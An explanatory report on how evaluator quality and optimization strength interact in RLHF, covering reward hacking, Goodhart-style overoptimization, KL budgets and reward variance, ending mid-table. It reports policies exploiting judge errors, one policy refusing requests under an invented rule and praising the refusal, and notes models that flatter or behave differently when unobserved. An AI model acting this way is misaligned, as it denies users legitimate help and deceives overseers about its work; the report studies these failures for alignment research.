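# When a stronger evaluator does not produce a better-aligned AI model

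## What does it mean to put an evaluator inside an optimization loop?

Pretraining produces a language model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns that model into an assistant. In part of post-training, the model learns to imitate good answers. In another part, the model writes its own answers, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The best-known version of this second method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as a method for problems that are hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer.

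People are too slow and too expensive to grade every answer in a long training run, so a second model usually does it. The model under training is the *policy*, and whatever scores its outputs is the *evaluator*. The *optimization loop* is the repeated cycle in which the policy writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and training uses the scores to change the policy. A better evaluator sometimes produces a better-aligned policy, meaning one that does more of what people want from it. A single training step shows why it doesn't always do so.

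### One turn of the loop

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) ran a loop small enough to follow step by step. One of the policies was a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the prompts were grade-school math problems. At each step, the policy received eight problems and wrote eight solutions to each. The solutions differed because a language model picks its words partly at random. A separate model, the judge, then read each problem and solution, without the correct answer, and judged whether the final answer was right. The judge was frozen, meaning its weights never changed during the run. Each solution's score measured how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No", on a scale from 0 to 1.

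The algorithm then uses the scores to update the policy. Suppose four solutions to one problem score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average of 0.55. The algorithm subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores, which gives roughly +1.2, +0.8, −0.8 and −1.2. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make the first two solutions more probable and the last two less probable. The updated policy then attempts the next eight problems, and the process repeats for 150 steps or more.

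This step does not use the correct answer. One of Wang's problems requires adding 5, 8 and 28 pictures, which makes 41. At step 57, the policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31, and a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the answer a score of 0.82. If 0.82 was above the average for its group, the update made that wrong answer more likely.

The evaluator's score is the *proxy reward*, because it stands in for the *gold reward*, the measure of what the developers really want. The loop maximizes the proxy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the standard objective as

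average proxy reward − λ × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy).

The second term is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. It is the average, over outputs the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. It is measured in nats. At 1 nat, a typical output has become about 2.7 times as probable as it was, and at 10 nats, about 22,000 times. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Some experimenters, including Wang, set λ to zero and record the KL as training goes on. A limit on the total movement is called a *KL budget*.

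### Evaluators and optimizers

The classic evaluator in RLHF is a reward model. Developers build it by modifying a language model to output a single number instead of the next word. They then train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, so that it gives that answer the higher number. The trained model scores any answer it receives, without giving reasons.

An AI judge is a language model that gives its verdict in words. A developer can prompt an existing model to act as a judge or fine-tune it for judging. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fine-tuned judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges answer immediately, and others write out their reasoning first.

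A critic can also help the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google Gemini model to solve a math problem and then, under a different prompt, to argue that the solution is wrong. A weaker frozen judge reads both the solution and the critique and votes eight times. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The critic can gain reward by exposing real errors, but also by persuading the judge that correct answers are wrong.

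The simplest optimization method, best-of-n selection, changes no weights. The policy generates n answers, and the evaluator selects the one it scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence from the starting policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers therefore moves the output about 6 nats from the starting policy, and picking the best of 60,000, the largest n tested, moves it about 10.

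Policy-gradient reinforcement learning does change the weights, as in Wang's example. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind much of early RLHF, trains an extra network to predict the reward and reinforces answers that earn more than predicted. (Reinforcement-learning papers often call this network a "critic" too, but it is unrelated to a critic that argues before a judge.) *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the extra network and compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Wang used GRPO, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it to train a much larger model.

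In online preference optimization, the policy writes two answers, the evaluator picks one, and the algorithm raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen reference model as the baseline. "Online" means that the pairs come from the current policy rather than from a dataset collected beforehand. Raychev and colleagues trained all their main policies with one such algorithm, online direct preference optimization (online DPO).

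### What "more capable" can mean

An evaluator can improve in several ways, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the rest.

Size is the easiest property of an evaluator to vary. Gao and colleagues trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same amount of data. They also kept the size fixed at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons used for training. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

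Judges that reason can also be made to reason for longer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens (pieces of words) before giving a score. Their agreement with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was 80, 86 and 89 respectively, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

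An evaluator's judgments also depend on the information and tools it has. When Liu and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf 14-billion-parameter judge a scoring guide for each request, written by gpt-oss-120b, its agreement with that model rose from 42 to 61. After they fine-tuned the judge, the same guides added only about two points. Tools can matter more than guides. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model write programs and then judge them by reading them. It accepted about 58 percent, although only about 30 percent passed their unit tests. A judge of any size that could run those tests would have known which programs passed.

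Experiments often change more than one of these at a time. Liu and colleagues' main reasoning judges learned partly by copying gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, which their non-reasoning judges never saw, so the two groups differed in information as well as thinking time. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning and their other judges by imitation. Both studies can show that one judge trained a better policy than another, but neither comparison alone can show which difference between the judges was responsible.

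### Measuring a model and training against the measurement

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 20 right and 80 wrong, and a judge accepts 18 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct on 90 of the 100 answers. That may be good enough if the aim is only to measure the policy, because measuring does not change the errors, and anyone who knows their rate can allow for them.

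If the same imperfect judge is put in the loop and the policy learns to write only the kinds of answer the judge accepted, 18 of every 26 answers are right, and accuracy rises from 20 percent to 69. But the judge's 90 percent accuracy applied to a mix of answers that the policy no longer produces. The judge now accepts everything the policy writes, so its verdicts don't distinguish the remaining wrong answers from the right ones. If some type of wrong answer gets slightly higher scores than an honest solution, or gets accepted on problems the policy can't solve, further training makes that type more common.

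An evaluator's *static accuracy* is how often it is right on a fixed test set, while its *on-policy accuracy* is how often it is right on what the current policy writes. Razin and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks for reward models report static accuracy, but training depends on on-policy accuracy. Static accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well an evaluator trains a policy.

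Zhou's main experiment shows the drift in real models. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers, and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent. Zhou also froze the original judge and tested it on only wrong answers. It accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers produced before training and 89 percent of those produced after the first round. Because the judge was the same, the increase came from a change in the wrong answers. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason step by step, the gap between acceptance and correctness after training was around 10 percentage points instead of 74.

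*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward by exploiting the evaluator's errors. *Overoptimization* occurs when the gold reward first rises and then falls as the proxy reward keeps rising. One remedy is to keep retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest outputs, as *DeepSeekMath* did in some of its runs. Most experiments that compare evaluators keep them fixed instead, because an evaluator that changes during a run is hard to compare with others.

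### Where the gold reward comes from

To detect any of this, an experimenter needs the gold reward, which in ordinary RLHF would mean asking people about every policy at every stage. Gao and colleagues instead used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and trained policies against the smaller models. The large model then scored what the policies wrote. Since it can score any number of answers, the experimenters could track both the proxy and the gold reward throughout a run. Liu and colleagues used the same design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, and Raychev and colleagues used a judge with 32 billion parameters trained on Reddit votes on short stories.

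Where problems have known answers, an answer key can do the same job. Wang, Zhou, and Kenton and colleagues all hid the key from the judge and used it to check the policy. A key also makes a *ground-truth control* possible: an otherwise identical run in which true correctness replaces the judge's score. This control helps show whether the judge is responsible when a policy fails to improve. In Wang's results, no judge produced a clear gain in accuracy on fresh problems for either of two policies. With true correctness as the reward, the larger policy gained about 5 percentage points, so the judges do seem to have been the problem for that policy. The smaller policy gained about 2 points, too few to tell from chance, so even a perfect judge would not have visibly helped it in a run of that length.

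Neither design fully measures alignment. Gao and colleagues say that theirs leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people intend. A gold model can also fail outright. In Liu and colleagues' runs, one policy learned to refuse the user's request, invent a rule that forbade it, and append a note praising the refusal. The gold judge scored this highly, even after the experimenters rewrote its instructions to catch the trick. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge belongs to the same model family as the judges it was grading. In one of their runs with a high gold reward, 94 percent of the stories opened with the same line, which few readers would call good writing.

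Answer keys are much harder to exploit, but they check only the final answer, not how the policy reached it. A model can get every answer right and still flatter its users, hide its mistakes, or behave differently when it expects nobody to check. Most of the evidence concerns correctness and preference scores because researchers can easily measure these parts of alignment thousands of times. Results about gold reward apply only to these parts.

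A fair comparison of two evaluators should hold constant the starting policy, the prompts, the optimizer and the amount of optimization. KL is a reasonable measure of that amount within one method but a bad one across methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n selection does. Kenton and colleagues note that without true answers nobody can tell when a policy has reached its peak, so in practice a developer gets the policy at the end of the run. The comparison should therefore measure how much that final policy's gold reward changes when only the evaluator improves.

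## When does the evaluator limit the result, and when does the optimization?

The gold reward of a trained policy depends on how good the evaluator is and how hard the training loop optimizes against it. At a given point, a run is *evaluator-limited* if a better evaluator would raise the gold reward but more optimization would not. It is *optimization-limited* if more or better optimization would raise the gold reward but a better evaluator would not. A run can start out optimization-limited and end up evaluator-limited. At many points both changes would help, so neither term applies.

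Whether the evaluator or the optimization limits the result depends mostly on what kind of errors the evaluator makes. This is easiest to see in best-of-n selection, because the policy stays fixed and a few lines of algebra describe the whole process.

### Picking the best of n with a noisy score

Suppose the gold rewards of a policy's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator's score is the gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and the gold reward. An answer that scores s standard deviations above the average score then has an expected gold reward ρs above average. The highest of n normal draws lies, on average, m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(10) is 1.54 and m(1,000) is 3.24. The expected gain in gold reward is therefore

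gain = ρ × m(n).

Raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.15 standard deviations of gold reward when the developer samples 10 answers, and 0.32 when the developer samples 1,000. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 adds 1.36 standard deviations with the weaker evaluator and 1.53 with the stronger one. Evaluator quality and optimization are therefore complements, meaning that more of either makes the other more valuable. A developer who samples 10 answers could match the evaluator upgrade by sampling about 15 instead, while one who samples 1,000 would need about 4,500.

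Under these assumptions, improving the evaluator and optimizing more both always help, so neither is ever the only limit. Overoptimization can't happen either, because the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues prove a closely related result in raw units, that each extra point of proxy reward brings ρ² points of gold reward. That is 0.64 points when ρ is 0.8 and 0.81 when ρ is 0.9. The rest of each point comes from selecting answers whose scores are too high by chance.

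Many evaluators only accept or reject, and for them the limits are much sharper. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for this case. Suppose the policy answers a problem correctly with probability p. The evaluator accepts correct answers at rate τ and wrong ones at its false-positive rate f. Each draw is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). If the developer draws N answers and submits a random one of those the evaluator accepted,

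chance of submitting a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and drawing more answers does not change it. The second factor is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows.

The judge from the previous section's example has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, with p = 0.2. One draw succeeds 18 percent of the time, ten draws 66 percent, and twenty draws 69.1 percent. The ceiling is 69.2 percent, so more draws would add almost nothing. Halving the false-positive rate changes nothing with a single draw, because a wrong answer fails whether or not the judge accepts it. It adds less than a point with two draws and 12 points with twenty, where the judge is the bottleneck.

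Real selectors show the same ceiling. Iyengar reports results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. With enough samples, at least one answer was correct on 98 percent of the problems. When the most common answer was chosen instead, accuracy leveled off near 43 percent.

### Large errors, and errors that depend on quality

Normally distributed errors do less harm because very large ones almost never occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines *heavy-tailed* errors, for which the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score most likely comes from an ordinary answer and one very large error.

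Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are independent of the gold reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns the expected gold reward to its starting value, because all of the optimization goes into finding errors. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper bound, the same selection raises the gold reward without limit.

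A KL budget doesn't prevent the bad case. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average proxy reward by more than 1 but moves only about 0.013 nats from its starting point. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x), producing them that often would move the policy about 1 nat. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and a gold reward no better than the starting policy's.

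Early evidence on whether real reward models behave like this is reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of a 7-billion-parameter chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that the reward model scored too highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of outputs would require 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They tested only two reward models and could not search every sequence, so their results make heavy tails unlikely in those models but do not rule them out.

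The theory predicts no overoptimization when errors are light-tailed, but Gao and colleagues observed some. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors depend on quality. They construct a case in which the gold reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when the gold reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The evaluator is right on average at every quality level, but almost all of its highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. The expected gold reward stays between −1 and 1 however hard the developer selects for high scores.

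El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a *weak* form of the law, where further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. When the two are jointly normal, the expected goal grows in proportion to the selected score, with slope

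(Var G + Cov) / (Var G + Var E + 2 Cov),

where G is the goal, E the error and Cov their covariance. Dependence changes the slope, but the slope is the same at every level of selection, so this model can't produce a gold reward that rises and then falls. Their second example can produce serious harm. In it the error is heavy-tailed, and the worst outputs are the likeliest to receive huge errors. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal to its minimum. It is a constructed example, but it shows what to worry about: an evaluator that wildly overrates some particular kind of bad answer.

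### The rise and fall of gold reward

The measurements that started this line of work came from Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model. In the main comparison they varied only the size of the proxy, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold reward. Two simple curves fit the results:

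best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trial and error, so the fit alone would prove little. But they settled on the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its predictions then held for up to 60,000.

In both formulas α sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the evaluator's failures drag it back down. The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve is where its slope, α − β log d − β, equals zero. That gives

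d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak height of βd*.

For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly under both methods. α also changed with size in best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning it changed so little that Gao and colleagues could fit every size with the same value.

In an illustrative pair of evaluators, both have α = 1, but the better one has β = 0.3 and the worse one has β = 0.4. The numbers come from the formula, not from an experiment.

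| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.4 | Gold reward, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.46 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 0.69 | 3.09 (peak) |

At d = 1 the two evaluators give identical results, and a developer who compared them there would conclude that the better one was a waste of effort. The run is optimization-limited at that point. At d = 4.48 the worse evaluator has reached its peak. Further optimization against it only does damage, while the better evaluator would add 0.67 immediately and more later, so the run is evaluator-limited. In between, both changes help. (Below d = 1 the formula puts the worse evaluator ahead, which is an artifact. Gao and colleagues say that the curve probably doesn't hold near zero, where its slope is infinite.)

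Gao and colleagues attribute most of β, the coefficient that makes the gold reward fall, to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. On this reading, α includes the effect of the ordinary noise in the previous calculation, and β measures how badly the evaluator fails on unfamiliar answers.

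A KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold reward in these runs. It made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

Retraining the evaluator is more promising, at least in theory. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold reward. In the table's example, using two rounds instead of one would raise the weaker evaluator's final gold reward from 1.79 to about 3.0. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances d add up. They didn't test either assumption in a multi-round run.

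Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy exploits an evaluator faster. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The result was similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. So in this setup, the location of the peak depended on the evaluator rather than the size of the policy. The test covered only two policy sizes, however, and neither policy was capable enough to work out how to fool its evaluator. Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

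In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern with methods that train the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted their results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it.

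This result could be consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings. Direct methods have no separate reward model and instead derive the reward from the policy's own probabilities. A bigger policy therefore also means a bigger evaluator, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

So far this report has treated an evaluator's errors as equally harmful whether the developer uses the evaluator to select answers or to train the model. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested this assumption by degrading one evaluator and using it both ways. A 1-billion-parameter model answered grade-school math problems, and Hou randomly flipped some of the verdicts from the answer checker. With correct verdicts, best-of-32 selection raised accuracy from 21 percent to 77 percent. With 10 percent of verdicts flipped, selection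 raised accuracy to 53 percent, keeping 57 percent of that gain. Hou then trained the model with GRPO on verdicts degraded in the same way, and two runs kept 91 and 106 percent of the gain from training on correct verdicts.

Averaging explains the difference. Take a question where 1 answer in 32 is correct. The degraded checker accepts about three wrong answers as well, and selection has to bet on one of the accepted answers straight away. Training makes no such bet. It nudges the policy a little toward everything the checker accepted, over thousands of answers, and random mistakes mostly cancel out. If the checker flips a share ε of its verdicts, the expected reward is

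(1 − 2ε) × correctness + ε.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the added ε, and its rescaling of the rewards largely makes up for the smaller multiplier. This only works if the scores differ enough across the policy's own answers to leave some signal after the average is subtracted. How much the scores differ is a separate matter from how accurate they are.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a theory of where training ends up. Let w be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, and let J be the evaluator's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. In their idealized model of GRPO, w changes over time at the rate

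−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, w shrinks toward zero, and the size of J affects only how fast. If J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. At J = 0 it learns nothing. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

In such a run, a better evaluator has the same effect as more training steps, so the two are substitutes, whereas in selection they are complements. A developer with time to spare can accept a noisy evaluator and train for longer, so optimization limits the run. The theory assumes that the policy sometimes answers correctly at the start and that training continues indefinitely, but real runs stop. When Hou flipped 30 percent of the verdicts, two runs had kept 61 and 83 percent of the gain after 60 steps.

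These results depend heavily on the errors being random. A randomly flipped verdict has no pattern, so the policy can't learn to cause one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty evaluators and found that whether errors were random mattered more than how often they occurred. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though with a fixed training budget they also lowered final accuracy. False positives that the policy could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they were rare at first.

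In two other runs of Hou's experiment, the checker limited the result because it rewarded answers for having the right format and ignored whether they were correct. The policy reached a format rate of 97 percent, which left almost no further reward to earn, and the runs kept only 16 and 30 percent of the accuracy gain. A checker that tested correctness would have fixed this, but longer training could not have.

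This may also be why α was nearly constant in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs but not in best-of-n selection. Random errors average out over a training run but can still affect which sample best-of-n selects. Errors that the policy can exploit would show up in β under either method. This is a guess, since neither paper tests the connection.

### Matching the KL budget to the evaluator

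If too little optimization wastes a good evaluator and too much exploits a bad one's errors, the KL budget should depend on how good the evaluator is. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) construct a worst case of over-optimization, in which the evaluator's error falls on a single answer that the policy writes about three times in every N draws. Because the answer is rare, its error can be very large without much affecting the evaluator's average error. But best-of-N will draw it at least once about 95 percent of the time. The shortfall from the best policy then grows in proportion to √N times the evaluator's typical error, so a developer who quadruples the number of draws must also halve that error to keep the shortfall from growing.

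Real evaluators are usually less perverse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much gold reward any policy could gain from a given amount of preference data. In their model there is a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed gold reward of standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p, so p measures how much different prompts overlap. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget of K nats. The expected gain over the starting policy is then at most

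σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two quantities inside the braces come from separate arguments, and both are short.

For the KL half, start from the fact that the starting policy picks responses without any knowledge of their rewards, so its rewards have the tails of a normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how far an average can shift when a distribution moves by K nats. For any positive number t, it gives

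gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This argument doesn't depend on the evaluator's quality, so even someone who knew every gold reward could gain no more than σ√(2K) while staying within K nats.

The data half comes from counting responses and does not depend on the KL budget. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They give no information about any other response, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. Of the responses in the data, about 2pM at most suit a given prompt. At best, a policy would know the exact rewards of all of these and pick the highest. The expected maximum of k normal draws is at most σ√(2 log k) above the mean, and adding one to k for the option of picking none of them gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

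The smaller of the two limits sets the bound. Suppose a developer collects ten times as much data, so that pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000. With a budget of 3 nats, optimization is the limit, and the bound stays at 2.45σ. With a budget of 20 nats, the evaluator is the limit, and the bound rises from 3.90σ to 4.45σ. The two limits are equal at 7.6 nats with the smaller dataset and at 9.9 nats with the larger one.

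Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM), so each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies about 2.3 more nats. In best-of-n selection, where KL is roughly log n − 1, the useful number of draws grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. For large budgets, they also construct datasets and policies that come within a factor of about √2 of the bound, so it isn't very loose.

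To test how the amount of training data affects the peak gold reward, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each, which gives a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward reached as n increased. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80 percent for a curve in √M and 57 percent for a straight line in M.

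The experiment shows that returns to data diminish very steeply, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent for the smallest proxy, too close to the figure for √(log M) to favor either formula, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when the preference labels were noisy. The two larger proxies favored √(log M) more clearly. The fits were nearly identical when the experimenters replaced best-of-n with an idealized version of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, in which they reweighted the same responses by their scores.

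The fit is a little surprising, because the theory leaves out generalization, which is the purpose of a reward model. The theory assumes that a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared, but every test response in the experiment answered a prompt that the proxies had never seen, so all of the gain came from generalization. The overlap p stands in for this effect, but nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The formula can therefore help estimate how much to increase a KL budget after collecting more data, but not what the initial budget should be. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, which they weren't on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

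The bound also flattens where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, because it describes the best policy anyone could extract from the data, and that policy would leave any surplus KL budget unused. An ordinary optimizer uses the surplus to exploit the evaluator's errors. Past the crossing point, the theory predicts only that further optimization won't help. How much damage further optimization does depends on the kinds of error described above.

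Gao and colleagues found that longer training can't easily replace preference data. Training a reward model for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold scores than one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. But preference data is only one ingredient of a good evaluator, and the bound has no term for the evaluator's size, reasoning or tools. A judge that can run a program's tests gets information that more comparisons would not supply, so log(pM) is the wrong limit for it.

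The KL budgets in nats also don't carry over to every method. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A developer who uses PPO can apply the principle that a better evaluator allows a larger budget, but has to find the size of that budget by checking the policy against trusted labels during training.

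## Why can a more accurate evaluator train a policy more slowly?

A policy can learn from an evaluator only if the evaluator gives the policy's answers different scores. Suppose a judge ranks eight answers perfectly but gives them all scores between 0.7101 and 0.7108. Once the algorithm subtracts the average, every score is close to zero, so the policy barely changes. A judge that gets part of the order wrong but scores the best answer well above the rest can train the policy faster. Razin and colleagues proved that the difference in speed can be arbitrarily large, and then looked for it in real training runs.

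### Ranking and spread

They define *accuracy* on pairs of outputs, as the share of pairs that the evaluator puts in the same order as the gold reward. The size of the gap between two scores has no effect on it. *Reward variance* does depend on the gaps. For one prompt, it is

average of (score − average score)²,

where both averages run over the outputs the current policy writes, weighted by how often it writes them. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn outputs. If the policy never writes terrible answers, an evaluator's ability to tell them from good ones adds nothing to the variance.

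A small example shows why the gaps matter. The simplest possible policy is a table with one adjustable number for each output, where a higher number makes the output more probable. Policy-gradient training changes each number in proportion to

push = probability of the output × (its score − the average score).

Suppose there are only three outputs and two evaluators, A and B.

| Output | Probability | Gold reward | A's score | A's push | B's score | B's push |
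|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.300 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.0045 | 1.0 | +0.2100 |
| Vague answer | 0.699 | 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.0035 | 0.0 | −0.2098 |
| Gibberish | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.0010 | 0.1 | −0.0002 |

A ranks all three outputs correctly. B gets one of the three pairs wrong, scoring gibberish above a vague answer. This mistake hardly matters, because the policy writes gibberish only once in a thousand tries. But A gives the correct answer and the vague one nearly the same score, which affects almost every step. The reward variance is 0.001 under A and 0.21 under B, and the gold reward at first rises about 50 times as fast under B.

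### The theorem and its consequences

Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that the time policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3).

If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes 10 times as long. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and how sensitive the network is to changes in its weights. The bound applies to ordinary language models and to any reward, including the gold reward. Low variance guarantees slow training, but because the bound is only a minimum, training can also be slow when variance is high. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse for a basic policy-gradient method, showing that the expected improvement in the training reward is at least proportional to the prompt's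 reward variance.

The proof starts from the fact that the gradient shrinks toward zero as the variance does, because the evaluator gives the policy's likely outputs nearly the same score. A tiny gradient could still grow quickly once training begins, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink. The policy therefore starts on a plateau that it can't leave quickly, and no measure of its quality changes quickly either.

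A perfectly accurate evaluator can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly. If an evaluator keeps the gold reward's ranking but compresses all the scores into an interval of width 1/T, the variance is at most 1/T², and the training time grows at least in proportion to T, which can be as large as we like. Razin and colleagues also construct an evaluator that gives a high score to one good output and ranks nearly all the other pairs backwards. Its training time is at most proportional to 1 divided by the probability the policy initially gives that good output. That can still be a very long time, since any particular page of text is extremely improbable, but it doesn't grow with T. The same construction works for almost any two levels of accuracy, so at nearly every level some evaluators train a policy quickly and others slowly, and the theorem is no reason to prefer inaccurate ones.

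The other consequence is that the best evaluator depends on the policy. Suppose two evaluators each give +1 to a single good answer and −1 to everything else, but they pick different answers. A policy that often writes the answer one evaluator rewards gets a large reward variance from that evaluator and almost none from the other. The ranking of the evaluators reverses for a policy that often writes the other answer instead, even if both policies start with the same gold reward.

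These results all assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The two consequences also assume a tabular policy, like the one in the example. In a real network, making one answer more likely also affects similar answers, and nobody has proved the same separation for that case.

### Seven rewards for one policy

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A public reward model called ArmoRM provided the gold reward. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself and how many from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of other models' answers. They also trained policies directly on the gold reward and on a flattened version of it, which multiplied the scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts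 without changing any rankings.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Static accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
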